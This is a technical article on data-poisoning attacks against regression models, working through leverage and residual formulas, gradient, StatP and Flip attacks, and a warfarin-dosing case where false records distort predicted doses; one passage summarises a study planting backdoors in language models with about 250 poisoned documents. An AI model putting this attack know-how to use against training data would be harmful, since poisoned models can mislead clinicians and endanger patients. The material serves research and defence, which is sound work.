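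Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, proved a related result for backdoor attacks on classifiers, in which an attacker adds a fixed pattern, called a trigger, to the features of some training records and changes those records' labels. For squared loss with a ridge penalty, the trigger has the greatest effect when it lies along the combination of features in which the clean data vary least. The proof assumes normally distributed features and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, but experiments with a neural network trained on photographs showed the same tendency.

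They also found that making the trigger stronger during training eventually weakens the attack. The one-feature formula behaves in the same way. If p false records lie at a distance u from the mean of a feature that the clean model ignores, their residual r is the same at any distance, and the coefficient becomes

p u r / (S(1 + p/n) + p u²)

where S is again the sum of squared deviations. The numerator grows with u and the denominator with u². With three false records and S = 1, the coefficient peaks at 0.85r when u is about 0.59, and it falls to 0.10r when u is 10. A small coefficient is enough to fit a record with an enormous feature value, so the extreme record changes little for ordinary patients.

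### Small groups

Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients carry a gene variant and need 20 mg of a drug a week, while the other 980 need 35 mg. A regression with a single feature, 1 for carriers and 0 for everyone else, gives an intercept of 35 and a carrier coefficient of −15. An attacker then adds 20 false carriers with a recorded dose of 65 mg, which make up about 2% of the data. The average dose among recorded carriers rises to 42.5 mg, so the coefficient becomes +7.5. The model now predicts more than twice the dose that genuine carriers need, while its predictions for everyone else remain correct.

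The attack barely raises the overall error. Each genuine carrier's prediction is off by 22.5 mg, or 506 when squared, but carriers are only 2% of the patients, so the MSE rises by about 10. If the model's errors were otherwise around 12 mg, its MSE would go from 144 to 154, and the typical error from 12 mg to 12.4 mg. A hospital that checked only the average accuracy could easily miss the attack.

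With g genuine carriers and q false ones, the predicted dose moves a fraction q/(g + q) of the way to the false value. The table shows the effect of 20 false carriers on groups of different sizes, always among 1,000 genuine patients.

| Genuine carriers | Predicted carrier dose (mg/week) | Carrier coefficient | Rise in overall MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24.1 | −10.9 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 42.5 | +7.5 | 10.1 |
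| 2 | 60.9 | +25.9 | 3.3 |

The smaller the group, the more the false records harm each member. The overall MSE rises most when the false records match the genuine ones in number, because false records shift the coefficient less in a larger group, and a smaller group contributes fewer errors to the average. This maximum increase equals the ceiling (p/n)R²/4, with R = 45. If the dataset had no genuine carriers, a single false one would determine the coefficient, however many other patients there were.

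No calculation can solve the problem from these records alone. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2020) considers data in which a feature equals 1 in a share η of the records and 0 in the rest. The true coefficient is either R or −R, where R now stands for the size of that coefficient. An attacker who can corrupt a share η of the responses can make the two cases look identical, so every method has an MSE of the order of ηR² in at least one of them. The paper shows that the same is true if the corrupted records are selected at random but the attacker can also change their features, since he can turn 0s into 1s. In the dosing example, the data contain 20 carriers at 20 mg and 20 at 65 mg, and only outside knowledge, such as a pharmacologist's, can settle which group is real.

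The argument fails if the attacker can neither choose which records to corrupt nor change their features. Corrupting a random 2% of the responses would affect 0.4 of the 20 carriers on average. Against this weaker attacker, Chen and colleagues found a method whose error, given enough data, depends on the ordinary noise in the responses and not on R. Whether 2% is dangerous therefore depends on whether a contributor can choose which patients to report.

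### Many features

The average leverage of the clean records equals the number of coefficients divided by the number of records, because the leverages in any OLS fit with no redundant features sum to the number of coefficients. This average is 2/100 in the evenly spread example and would be 50/100 in a model with 50 coefficients.

Real models often have many more features than the original tables. Jagielski and colleagues replaced each categorical feature with one 0/1 column per category, which increased the warfarin data from 67 features to 167 and a house-price dataset from 81 to 275. They trained on about 467 records from each dataset, a third of the 1,400 they used. The average leverage could therefore be as high as 0.36 for warfarin and 0.59 for houses, or less where columns duplicate each other. At a point with leverage 0.36, three identical false records move the OLS prediction about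 halfway to the false response. With two coefficients and the same number of training records, they would move it about 1% of the way. Each rare category also becomes a small group with its own coefficient.

A false record with high leverage does not necessarily harm everyone, because the model may fit it without changing its other predictions. The attacker also benefits from a large residual, which is possible because the clean model's predictions can be extreme where several features are extreme at once. Suppose ten independent features are evenly spread between 0 and 1, each has a coefficient of 0.2, and the intercept is −0.5. Responses average 0.5 and almost always lie between 0 and 1. A record with all ten features equal to 1 has a predicted response of 1.5, so a false response of 0 has a residual of −1.5. Every entry is within its allowed range, although the combination would look strange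 to anyone who examined the whole record.

| Five false records per 100 clean | One feature | Ten features |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage × number of false records | 0.2 | 1.55 |
| Residual from the clean fit | −0.8 | −1.5 |
| Rise in clean MSE | 0.0044 | 0.027 |
| Typical added error | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Standard deviation of clean responses | 0.17 | 0.18 |

With ten features, the false records add an error nearly as large as the natural variation in the responses, so the poisoned model is little better than predicting the average response for every patient. A model with one feature keeps most of its accuracy when the same share of records is false.

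The experiments of Jagielski and colleagues are consistent with this pattern but do not prove it. In their results for LASSO at a poisoning rate of 20%, the strongest optimized attacks reported for each dataset raised the MSE to 0.369 on house prices and 0.038 on loan interest rates. The loan model had 89 features, about a third as many as the house model. The poisoned house model did worse than predicting 0.5 for every house, which would give an MSE of at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the datasets also differ in other ways, and the researchers suggest that the loans suffered less because a straight line fitted them poorly even before poisoning. Scatter around the line does not itself reduce the shift in the coefficients, but a model that explains little makes predictions close to the middle of the range. No permitted response can be more than 0.5 away from a prediction of 0.5, so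 false records have less effect on such a model.

### How the error grows with the poisoning rate

When the poisoning rate ε is small, M_p hardly affects the matrix in the mixture formula, so the shift in the coefficients is roughly proportional to ε and the rise in MSE is roughly proportional to ε². Halving the poisoning rate therefore roughly halves the shift and cuts the added error to about a quarter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) proved in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* that this scaling holds generally for smooth loss functions with a well-defined minimum on clean data.

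In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied ridge regression on a mix of real records and synthetic ones generated by other models. Their results apply to any training data whose responses follow different coefficients from the real ones. With ample data, the extra error approaches the square of the deviating share times a measure of the mismatch between the two sets of coefficients. This error can be small, but enlarging the dataset does not remove it if the deviating share stays the same. They emphasize that even 1% of synthetic data can produce this effect.

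A permanent error may still be too small to matter. Suppose 1% of the records have ordinary values of x but follow the reversed line 0.8 − 0.6x. The squared gap between this line and the true one averages 0.12, so the permanent error is 0.01² × 0.12, or 0.000012. If the responses have random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, sampling error exceeds the permanent error until the dataset reaches about 1,700 records. Wrong responses do much more harm when an attacker also chooses the features. At a rate of 4.8%, records on the reversed line add 0.0003 to the MSE, one sixteenth of what the same share of records at (1, 0) adds.

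*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) found a similar permanent error when a model learns from a mixture of real and synthetic records in a single pass, adjusting its coefficients one record at a time. A two-stage training procedure avoided the error, but it presumably requires knowing which records are synthetic, which a defender wouldn't know about an attacker's records.

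At higher poisoning rates the effect levels off. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, analyzed ridge regression when an attacker adds a pattern of strength α to a share θ of the records and changes their labels. As the penalty approaches zero, the average response to the pattern is proportional to

α²θ / (1 + α²θ)

This has the same form as the fraction p h₀/(1 + p h₀) for identical false records. The success rate of an attack on an image classifier followed a similar curve. In one series of runs, the attack succeeded 77% of the time with 0.1% of the training images poisoned, 95% with 1% and 99% with 30%.

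How error grows with the poisoning rate depends on how many records there are for each feature. Halder and colleagues constructed a regression in which each record provides information about only one coefficient and some genuine values are extremely large. The method clips extreme values at a threshold. A higher threshold preserves more of the genuine signal but lets poisoned records do more damage, so the best setting depends on the poisoning rate. With ample data, a small share of the records for every coefficient is poisoned, and the error from poisoning grows with the square of the rate at a fixed threshold. When there are few records per coefficient, most coefficients have no poisoned records and a few have enough to ruin their estimates, so the error is proportional to the rate. This second case resembles the gene carrier example, where an attacker concentrates 2% of the data on 2%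 of the patients.

Choosing the best threshold changes the exponents. Let q describe how quickly large genuine values become rare, so that a higher q means fewer of them. The error then grows as ε^(2 − 2/q) with ample data and as ε^(q/(q + 2)) with few records per coefficient. Simulations matched both predictions. For q = 2, the exponents are 1 and 0.5, so reducing the poisoning rate a hundredfold would cut the error a hundredfold with ample data but only tenfold with few records per coefficient. The model is deliberately artificial, and real records usually provide information about many coefficients at once, so the exponents are a poor basis for forecasting the damage to a particular dataset. They do show that the quadratic rule can badly underestimate the harm from a small share of false records.

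### What a penalty can prevent

A ridge penalty makes the slope harder to shift when the clean inputs vary little. In the low-variation example, a penalty of λ = 0.02 on the slope, using the loss MSE + λw²/2, halves the clean slope from 0.60 to 0.30. The three false records at (1, 0) then lower it to −0.05, a shift of 0.35 instead of 0.67. But the final slope is almost the same as without the penalty, when it is −0.07. The penalty reduces the shift mainly by making the clean model worse, and it lowers the poisoned model's MSE on clean records only from 0.0047 to 0.0044.

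Penalties are more useful against false records that increase a coefficient. In the same example, three false records at (1, 1) raise the OLS slope from 0.60 to 0.77. With the penalty, the poisoned slope is 0.48, which is somewhat closer to the true value. But a defender rarely knows in advance whether an attacker will try to raise or lower a coefficient.

The strength of the penalty therefore has to suit the data. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) tested this on classifiers in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*. They found that a fixed penalty left the model vulnerable to attack if it was too weak and made the model inaccurate even without an attack if it was too strong. When they chose the strength using a small trusted dataset, it increased with the number of poisoned records and reduced their effect. They argue that earlier studies made penalized models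 look too vulnerable by keeping the penalty fixed during the attack. Their conclusion depends on having trusted records, and a penalty chosen on poisoned data may not give the same protection.

Granziol and Flynn's results give less support for penalties as a defense against backdoors. In their regression theory, changing the poisoned share affected the coefficients far more than changing the penalty did. A stronger penalty sometimes made the attack succeed more often. Success in their setting depends on how large the trigger's effect is relative to the ordinary scatter of the predictions, and a penalty shrinks both. The other study measured overall accuracy, while Granziol and Flynn measured the response to a trigger, and a penalty that improves accuracy does not necessarily weaken that response.

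### Share or absolute number

For the gene carriers, as in the evenly spread example, the error depends on the share of false records rather than their number. If the dosing dataset grew to 100,000 patients with 2,000 genuine carriers, the 20 false carriers would raise the predicted carrier dose from 20 mg to only 20.4 mg. The attacker would need 2,000 false carriers, still 2% of the data, to raise it to 42.5 mg again.

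Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 documents could plant a backdoor in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. That finding does not carry over to regression with limited values. The reason is probably that clean text almost never contains the trigger phrase and so does little to counteract the backdoor, whereas each additional clean record with features similar to those of the false records pulls the regression back toward the correct coefficients.

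## The most damaging records an attacker could add

False records at (1, 0) do great harm in the evenly spread example because they combine a large residual with the highest leverage in the permitted range. A graph is enough to find that point when there is only one feature, but finding the worst records with hundreds of features is a hard optimization problem. Researchers have approached it with gradients, simple statistical rules and commercial solvers.

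### A problem with two levels

An attacker who wants to cause general error looks for the false records that make the refitted model least accurate on clean data. Jagielski and colleagues write this as

maximize W(D′, β′) over the false records D_p,
where β′ minimizes L(D ∪ D_p, β)

Here D is the clean training set and L is the loss used for fitting, which is the MSE plus any penalty. W measures the damage as the error on D′, a set of clean records that may be D itself or a separate validation set. The attacker controls β′ only through the data. Changing a false record changes the fit, and the damage depends on the new fit.

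For p identical false records, the shift formula turns this into a single expression. If h₀ is their leverage and r₀ their residual from the clean OLS fit, then

rise in clean MSE = p²h₀r₀² / (n(1 + p h₀)²)

Five records at (1, 0) have a leverage of 0.04 and a residual of −0.8, which gives a rise of 0.0044, as before.

### The gradient of the damage

When the false records differ from one another, an attacker can improve them in small steps. That requires knowing how β′ responds to a small change in one false record, with features x_c and response y_c. Under OLS, the fitted coefficients satisfy the optimality condition

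Σ xᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ′) = 0

where the sum covers every record, clean or false. The condition still holds after the false record changes and the model is refitted, so the derivative of the left side must also be zero. Let A be the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the same records. Differentiating with respect to the false response gives x_c − A(∂β′/∂y_c) = 0, and therefore

∂β′/∂y_c = A⁻¹x_c

A feature value appears twice in the condition, once as a multiplier and once inside the prediction. Its derivative therefore has two parts:

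∂β′/∂x_cj = A⁻¹(e_j r_c − β′_j x_c)

Here x_cj is the record's jth feature, r_c is its residual from the poisoned fit, and e_j is a column with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the clean MSE with respect to the coefficients is 2M(β′ − β), and multiplying either derivative by it gives the rate at which the damage changes. Ridge regression adds the penalty to the diagonal of A.

Suppose the attacker adds one false record at (0.8, 0.3) to the 100 clean ones. The clean MSE then rises at a rate of 0.00019 per unit of x and falls at a rate of 0.00015 per unit of y, so the gradient points toward higher x and lower y, in the direction of (1, 0). About half of the effect of raising x comes from greater leverage, and the rest comes from the growing distance to the clean line. (Jagielski and colleagues also print a simplified derivative for x that puts the clean prediction in place of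 the false response. It gives 0.00009 here. Their attack uses the full gradient, so the slip does not affect their experiments.)

LASSO complicates the calculation because its penalty has a kink at zero, where a feature enters or leaves the model. Solla and Royset (2026), in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, smooth the inner problem with two extra terms and then gradually remove them. They prove that, under certain local conditions, their method approaches points where no small step brings a first-order improvement, though such a point may not be the best overall. Gradient attacks have the same limitation, so their results depend on the starting records.

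### Why the worst records sit near the edges

For fixed features, the OLS and ridge coefficients are linear functions of the responses. The clean MSE is therefore a convex quadratic function of each false response, so its maximum on any interval is at an endpoint. An attacker limited to responses between 0 and 1 can do the most damage possible using only 0 and 1.

A false record's features affect how much damage it does through both its leverage and its residual. The table shows the effect of adding five identical false records at each of several positions in the evenly spread example.

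| Position (x, y) | Leverage | Residual from clean line | Rise in clean MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.010 | −0.50 | 0.0006 |
| (0.8, 0) | 0.021 | −0.68 | 0.0020 |
| (1, 0) | 0.040 | −0.80 | 0.0044 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.040 | −0.30 | 0.0006 |
| (1, 1) | 0.040 | +0.20 | 0.0003 |
| (0, 1) | 0.040 | +0.80 | 0.0044 |

Records at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) are far from the clean line and do the most damage. Records at (1, 1) have the same leverage but are close to the line, so they do less damage than records with a mid-range input and a response of 0.

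Jagielski and colleagues also observed that the most effective false records lie near corners, but the most extreme feature values are not always the most damaging. For a given residual, the damage peaks when leverage equals 1/p and then declines, because the line passes so close to the false records that they pull it only slightly away from the clean ones. In the low-variation example, where leverage at x = 1 is 0.26, 25 identical records with a response of 0 raise the clean MSE by 0.018 at x = 1 but by 0.024 at x = 0.75. With only three such records, the damage is still greatest at the edge.

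### What each attack requires the attacker to know

The main attacks on regression differ in how much the attacker must know about the data and the model.

| Attack | Data needed | Knowledge of the model | What the attack sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline gradient attack | Training records or a substitute set | Learning algorithm | Features |
| Optimized gradient attack (2018) | Training records or a substitute set | Learning algorithm | Features, usually with responses |
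| Nopt (2020) | Training records or a substitute set | Learning algorithm | Features and responses |
| StatP (2018) | Means and covariances | Predictions from the trained model | Features and responses, at their limits |
| Flip (2020) | A substitute set and the permitted range of responses | None | Responses only |

Jagielski and colleagues adapted their baseline from the 2015 attack on feature selection by Xiao and colleagues. Their own version could also change the responses and measure damage on a validation set. Their statistical attack, StatP, doesn't use gradients. It draws features from a normal distribution with the same means and covariances as the training data, rounds them to 0 or 1, and gives each record whichever extreme response increases the loss more.

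StatP took about a tenth of a second on the house-price data, while the optimized attack took 337 seconds for ridge and 408 for LASSO. The optimized attack usually did more damage, but StatP beat it by 11% for LASSO on the loan data. On a set of PDF files labeled as malicious or harmless, StatP beat both gradient attacks by 40% for ridge. StatP is a cruder method, so a margin that large means the gradient attacks were not close to the true worst case.

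*With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* introduced Nopt, which uses nearly the same gradient calculation but maximizes the loss on the whole poisoned training set, including the false records. Including them can make an attack look stronger than it is. In the evenly spread example, five false records at (1, 0) produce an MSE of 0.0044 on the clean records but 0.025 on all 105, mostly because the model fits the false records badly. At a poisoning rate of 20%, Nopt produced a higher MSE than a rerun of the 2018 attack for all 16 combinations of dataset and model, and about four times as high on bike-sharing data. The paper attributes the difference to error on the training set, so some of Nopt's advantage may come from the false records' residuals.

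The Flip attack of Müller and colleagues uses no information about the model. It selects the records in a substitute dataset whose responses are closest to either limit, keeps their features and moves each response to the opposite limit. Suppose the substitute set matches the 100 clean records in the evenly spread example, and the attacker makes six false records. Flip selects the three records with the highest x and sets their responses to 0, then selects the three with the lowest x and sets theirs to 1. Both changes tilt the line downward. The clean MSE rises by 0.0047, more than three quarters of the 0.0060 rise caused by six records at (1, 0). Flip works well here because extreme responses occur at extreme feature values. If the relationship between feature and response were weaker, the selected records would have less leverage.

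Müller and colleagues tested Flip on 26 datasets and seven regression methods, using a quarter of each dataset as the attacker's substitute set. Adding 4% false records doubled the MSE of most methods, but two methods designed to resist outliers were less affected. They also found that adding 10% false records with StatP raised a neural network's MSE only from 0.051 to 0.055. Genuine records rarely lie in the corners where StatP puts its false ones, so a flexible model can fit both groups. A straight line can't shift toward the corners without changing its predictions elsewhere. Flip pairs genuine features with contradictory responses, which makes it harder for a flexible model to fit both groups.

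### Results for loans and house prices

Jagielski and colleagues tested their attacks on datasets of loan interest rates, house prices and warfarin doses. They split 1,400 records from each dataset equally between training, validation and testing, and averaged the results over five runs. Poisoning rates ranged from 4% to 20% in steps of four percentage points. The gradient attacks started from randomly chosen training records with the response y changed either to 1 − y ("inverted") or to 1 − y rounded to 0 or 1 ("extreme").

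The table gives the MSE for LASSO at a poisoning rate of 20%. The first row is the baseline attack.

| Starting responses | What the gradient adjusts | Where the attack measures damage | Loans | House prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted | Features | Training records | 0.027 | 0.054 |
| Extreme | Features | Training records | 0.033 | 0.172 |
| Inverted | Features and responses | Training records | 0.029 | 0.052 |
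| Extreme | Features and responses | Training records | 0.032 | 0.172 |
| Extreme | Features and responses | Validation records | 0.038 | – |
| Inverted | Features and responses | Validation records | – | 0.369 |

(The paper's tables attribute the 0.369 to inverted starting responses, but its text credits extreme ones.)

On house prices, the strongest attack produced 6.8 times the MSE of the baseline. The table offers little support for Jagielski and colleagues' view that much of this increase came from adjusting responses along with features. When the attack measured damage on training records, adjusting the responses made almost no difference. Starting from extreme responses, however, more than tripled the MSE on house prices. This fits the convexity argument, since the gradient cannot improve a response that is already at the better limit. The attacks with MSEs of 0.054 and 0.369 differ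 both in what the gradient adjusts and in where damage is measured, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributed. With inverted responses and both kinds of entry adjustable, switching from training to validation records alone raised the MSE from 0.052 to 0.369. One possible reason is that a model with 275 features and about 467 clean training records can keep fitting those records fairly well while becoming very inaccurate on others.

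A higher poisoning rate did not always make the attack stronger. The strongest house-price attack had reached an MSE of 0.369 at a poisoning rate of 12%, and its MSE was the same at 16% and 20%. The baseline rose from 0.034 to 0.054 over the same range.

### How to read an MSE ratio

The largest error that Jagielski and colleagues report is 155.7 times the clean MSE. They do not say which dataset and model produced it, although they give a factor of 60 for ridge regression on house prices. If the larger factor belongs to the LASSO result, an MSE of 0.369, the clean MSE was about 0.0024. The typical error, the square root of the MSE, would then have grown from about 5% of the price range to 61%. This 12.5-fold increase is easier to interpret than the factor of 155.7 because it compares errors in the same units as the prices.

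A ratio also depends heavily on how well the model fitted before the attack. If the clean records in the evenly spread example have random scatter that leaves the OLS line unchanged, five false records at (1, 0) still move the line by the same amount and add 0.0044 to the MSE, however large the scatter is.

| Typical error before | Typical error after | Clean MSE | Poisoned MSE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
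| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.0001 | 0.0045 | 45 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.0025 | 0.0069 | 2.8 |
| 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.0225 | 0.0269 | 1.2 |

An attack with a ratio of 45 can therefore leave a smaller final error than one with a ratio of 1.2. A better way to judge a poisoned model is to compare it with one that always predicts the mean response, whose MSE cannot exceed 0.25 when responses are scaled from 0 to 1. The poisoned house-price model had an MSE of 0.369, so it was less accurate than always predicting the mean.

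The loan model's MSE of 0.038 means a typical error of 19% of the range of interest rates, up from 16% under the baseline attack. A linear model fits the loan data poorly even without poisoning, so the clean MSE was high, which makes any ratio of poisoned to clean MSE smaller. But the poisoned MSE was also only a tenth of the house-price model's. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that false records can lie farther from the genuine ones when the genuine ones are close to a line, although the loan data also had far fewer features.

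### Attacks prepared on other records

An attacker who has never seen the training data can prepare false records using a substitute dataset. Jagielski and colleagues tested this and divided the resulting MSE by the MSE from an attack prepared on the actual training data. A ratio above 1 means that the attack prepared on the substitute dataset did more damage.

| Dataset | Optimized, LASSO | Optimized, ridge | StatP, LASSO | StatP, ridge |
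|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | 1.09 | 1.30 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Loans | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| House prices | 1.78 | 0.48 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

Nine of the 12 ratios are within 12% of 1, so keeping the training data secret gave little protection. The false records probably transfer well because the means, correlations and overall slope of a dataset are similar from one sample to another. The house price data had both the highest and the lowest ratio, which suggests that results are less stable when a model has many features relative to its number of training records.

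Optimized attacks prepared on substitute data did more damage than those prepared on the actual training data in five of six cases. If the latter had found the worst possible records, knowing the training data should not have been a disadvantage. Some of the difference may be chance, since the attacks were not optimized on the test records and each result averages only five runs, but it is also consistent with gradient attacks stopping at local maxima. The substitute records were for the same prediction task, so these experiments do not show whether an attack prepared on one city's house prices would work in another.

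### Closer approximations to the worst case

Later researchers replaced gradient steps with general-purpose optimization software. They turned the optimality condition of the fit into a constraint, so a solver could choose the false records and the coefficients together. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) reports that Suvak and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to linear regression and outperformed an earlier benchmark attack. Suvak and colleagues optimized only the numerical features and left the categorical ones fixed.

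Categorical features need separate treatment because each record must belong to exactly one category. A gradient attack can produce a house that is 40% in one neighborhood and 60% in another, and must then round those values. *Generating Poisoning Attacks Against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025) instead represents a feature's categories as 0/1 variables that must sum to 1. This makes the task a mixed-integer problem, in which some variables are continuous and others must be whole numbers. A leading commercial solver could find a proven optimum only with one false record and at most two numerical and two categorical features.

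For realistic datasets, Guedes-Ayala and colleagues alternate between optimizing the numerical features and switching each false record to the categories with the highest or lowest coefficients. They trained ridge models on 300 records and averaged the results over ten runs. On house prices at a poisoning rate of 20%, their attack produced a test MSE of 0.030, compared with 0.029 for the method of Suvak and colleagues. The increase ranged from 4% to 6% across poisoning rates. Optimizing the categories mattered more when they fixed the ridge penalty at λ = 0.1, where the increase ranged from 11% to 31%. They do not know how far their attack is from the true worst case.

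Published results for house prices with 20% poisoning differ widely. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues report an MSE of 0.030 for ridge. The 2020 rerun of the 2018 attack gave 0.07 for ridge and 0.085 for LASSO. The original LASSO result was 0.369, more than four times as high. An MSE from one paper is a poor benchmark for an attack in another because the studies differ in their penalties, training samples and objectives, and Guedes-Ayala and colleagues kept the false responses fixed.

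Moreira Costa and colleagues applied the solver approach to logistic regression, which predicts the probability of belonging to a class. On eight datasets, their reformulation produced much tighter upper limits on the possible damage within a fixed time, but it was still difficult to prove that an attack was the worst possible. The damage from a known attack is only a lower limit on the worst case. For OLS, the MSE on the clean training records can rise by at most (p/n)R²/4, but this limit may be far higher than any damage an attacker could achieve.

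### An exact answer for database indexes

The worst case is easier to find when the attacker has fewer choices, as in an attack on a learned database index. A database index uses an entry's key, such as an identification number, to find where the entry is stored. A learned index predicts that position from a line fitted to the ranks of the sorted keys, then searches nearby. In *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*, the attacker can insert only unused whole numbers between the lowest and highest genuine keys.

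In the paper's example, the genuine keys are 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, and the line fitted to their ranks has an MSE of 0.13. Inserting 25, in the middle of the widest gap, lowers the MSE to 0.07 because the keys become more evenly spaced. Inserting 12 raises it to 0.30, the highest value any single false key can produce. The paper proves that if any single false key raises the error, the most damaging one is next to a genuine key. As a false key moves across a gap, the error either only rises, only falls, or falls and then rises, so it is highest at one end of the gap.

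Choosing the best false key at each step does not always give the best set. In this example, the best first key is 12 and the best one to add next is 10, which brings the MSE to 0.56. Adding 37 and 38 instead brings it to 0.60. Kornaropoulos and colleagues proposed the step-by-step method in 2022 after it matched an exhaustive search on every dataset they tried, but the 2026 analysis shows that it can fail. It also proves that every false key in a best set is next to a genuine key or connected to one by an unbroken run of other false keys. For five false keys and 50 genuine ones spread over a range of 1,000, this cuts the number of combinations to check from trillions to at most about 88 million.

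For larger problems, the paper gives an upper limit on the damage that is quick to calculate. In 3,000 test cases with 1,000 keys each, this limit was on average 3% above the MSE caused by the step-by-step attack, and never more than 25% above. These results show that the step-by-step attack was close to the worst case in the tests, which has not been shown for the gradient attacks on house prices.

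Adding 4% false keys raised the MSE by up to ten times, but even 20% made lookups at most 1.6 times slower. Randomly chosen false keys barely affected lookup times. Lookups slow down much less than the MSE rises because the search widens its range by repeated doubling. If the prediction is eight times as far off, the search needs only about three more doublings. In dosing, a prediction eight times as far off makes the error in milligrams eight times as large.

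## Poisoned patient data and warfarin doses

An error in a drug dose is easier to relate to a patient's health than an MSE on a scale from 0 to 1. Jagielski and Müller both tested their attacks on records of patients who took warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too much warfarin causes bleeding, and too little lets clots form. Doctors use the international normalized ratio (INR) to measure how long a patient's blood takes to clot, and aim for a value between 2 and 3 in most patients. According to *Clinical Pharmacogenetics Implementation Consortium (CPIC) Guidelines for Pharmacogenetics-Guided Warfarin Dosing* (2016), complications from wrong doses are among the adverse events most often reported to the US Food and Drug Administration and a leading reason for emergency-room visits.

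The right dose also varies widely between patients. In the data that Jagielski and colleagues used, a tenth of patients needed 15.5 mg a week or less and another tenth needed 52.5 mg or more. The dose depends on age, body size, other drugs and genes. *Pharmacogenetic studies with oral anticoagulants* reports that known factors explain roughly half of the variation, with a single gene, VKORC1, accounting for about 27%. A formula that combines these factors can therefore improve on guesswork, but it still makes large errors for many patients, and errors caused by an attacker can be hard to distinguish from these.

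### The consortium's data and formula

The International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium (IWPC) pooled records of more than 5,700 patients from 22 research groups in 11 countries. Its original paper, *Estimation of the Warfarin Dose with Clinical and Pharmacogenetic Data* (2009), used 4,043 patients to fit a dosing formula and 1,009 others to test it. Johnson, Caudle and colleagues (2016) print the coefficients in the supplement to the CPIC guideline. The formula is linear, but it predicts the square root of the weekly dose in milligrams:

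√dose = 5.6044 − 0.2614 × age in decades + 0.0087 × height in cm + 0.0128 × weight in kg + adjustments

The adjustments depend on the patient's genes, race and other drugs. VKORC1 is the gene for the enzyme that warfarin blocks, and CYP2C9 is the gene for the enzyme that breaks down warfarin's more potent form. The table applies some of the adjustments to a 60-year-old who is 170 cm tall, weighs 80 kg and otherwise needs no adjustment.

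| Patient's difference | Added to √dose | Predicted dose (mg/week) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 42.8 |
| VKORC1, one A variant | −0.8677 | 32.2 |
| VKORC1, two A variants | −1.6974 | 23.4 |
| CYP2C9, two copies of variant 3 | −2.3312 | 17.7 |
| Takes amiodarone, a heart drug | −0.5503 | 35.9 |
| Takes a drug that speeds up warfarin's breakdown | +1.1816 | 59.6 |
| Two VKORC1 A variants and two copies of CYP2C9 variant 3 | −4.0286 | 6.3 |

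Because the formula squares its result, an error in a coefficient affects patients unequally. If false records raised the intercept by 1, the dose in the first row would rise by a third, from 42.8 to 56.8 mg. The dose in the last row would nearly double, from 6.3 to 12.3 mg. The first error is larger in milligrams, but the patient in the last row is far more sensitive to the drug.

Genetic data helped most for patients who needed very low or very high doses. Among patients who needed 21 mg a week or less, the full formula correctly identified 49.4%, compared with 33.3% for a version without genetic data. Among those who needed 49 mg or more, the figures were 24.8% and 7.2%. Both poisoning studies fitted new models, with many more features, to the consortium's records instead of attacking this published formula.

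### Dose changes at poisoning rates of 8% and 20%

Jagielski and colleagues kept only patients with an INR between 2 and 3. Their training set had 167 features and fewer than three records per feature. The table shows how much their optimized gradient attack changed patients' doses at a poisoning rate of 20%.

| Share of patients whose dose changed by at least this much | Ridge | LASSO |
|---|---|---|
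| 90% | 32% | 37% |
| 75% | 88% | 93% |
| 50% | 151% | 139% |
| 25% | 274% | 224% |
| 10% | 460% | 359% |

These figures are quantiles in the original table, but the paper's text presents some of them as averages. According to the text, 75% of patients had their dose changed "by an average of 93.49%" under LASSO, and half had an average change of 139%. Each figure is the smallest change in its group, so the group's average must be higher. The text also gives 359% as the maximum change for the most affected tenth of patients, but it is that group's minimum.

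The paper lists quantiles of the original doses in the same rows as quantiles of the change in dose, but the two figures in a row do not describe the same patients. Multiplying the 90th percentile of dose, 52.5 mg, by the 90th percentile of change would therefore give a meaningless result. The largest percentage changes probably occurred in patients who needed little warfarin, because an error of 20 mg is a much larger share of a 15 mg dose than of a 50 mg one.

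The percentages are absolute changes, so they do not show how many patients would have received too much warfarin and how many too little. A dose can fall by more than 100% only if the model predicts a negative number, which a linear model can do. For at least half of the patients, the poisoned model therefore either more than doubled the dose or predicted a negative one. For a patient on 30 mg a week, a change of 139% means either 72 mg or −12 mg, and nobody would dispense a negative dose.

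At a poisoning rate of 8%, the median change was 75% for a model that Jagielski and colleagues do not name. There were then 8.7 false records per 100 clean ones instead of 25, about a third as many, yet the median change was still about half as large. Scaling the LASSO result in proportion to this ratio would have given 48%, and scaling it with the ratio's square root would have given 82%. The ceiling on the typical error under OLS also grows with the square root.

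### What one contributor's share can do

Müller and colleagues used their Flip attack to test what an average contributor to the warfarin data could achieve alone. With 59 contributors, the average share is about 1.7%, so the attack added two false records for every 100 clean ones. They used data on 5,528 patients, with 177 features. Their general method of splitting data would leave about 3,300 patients for training, so the attack would add 66 false records.

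| Model | Mean absolute error, clean (mg/week) | Poisoned (mg/week) | Loss of acceptable doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 8.49 | 10.99 | 22% |
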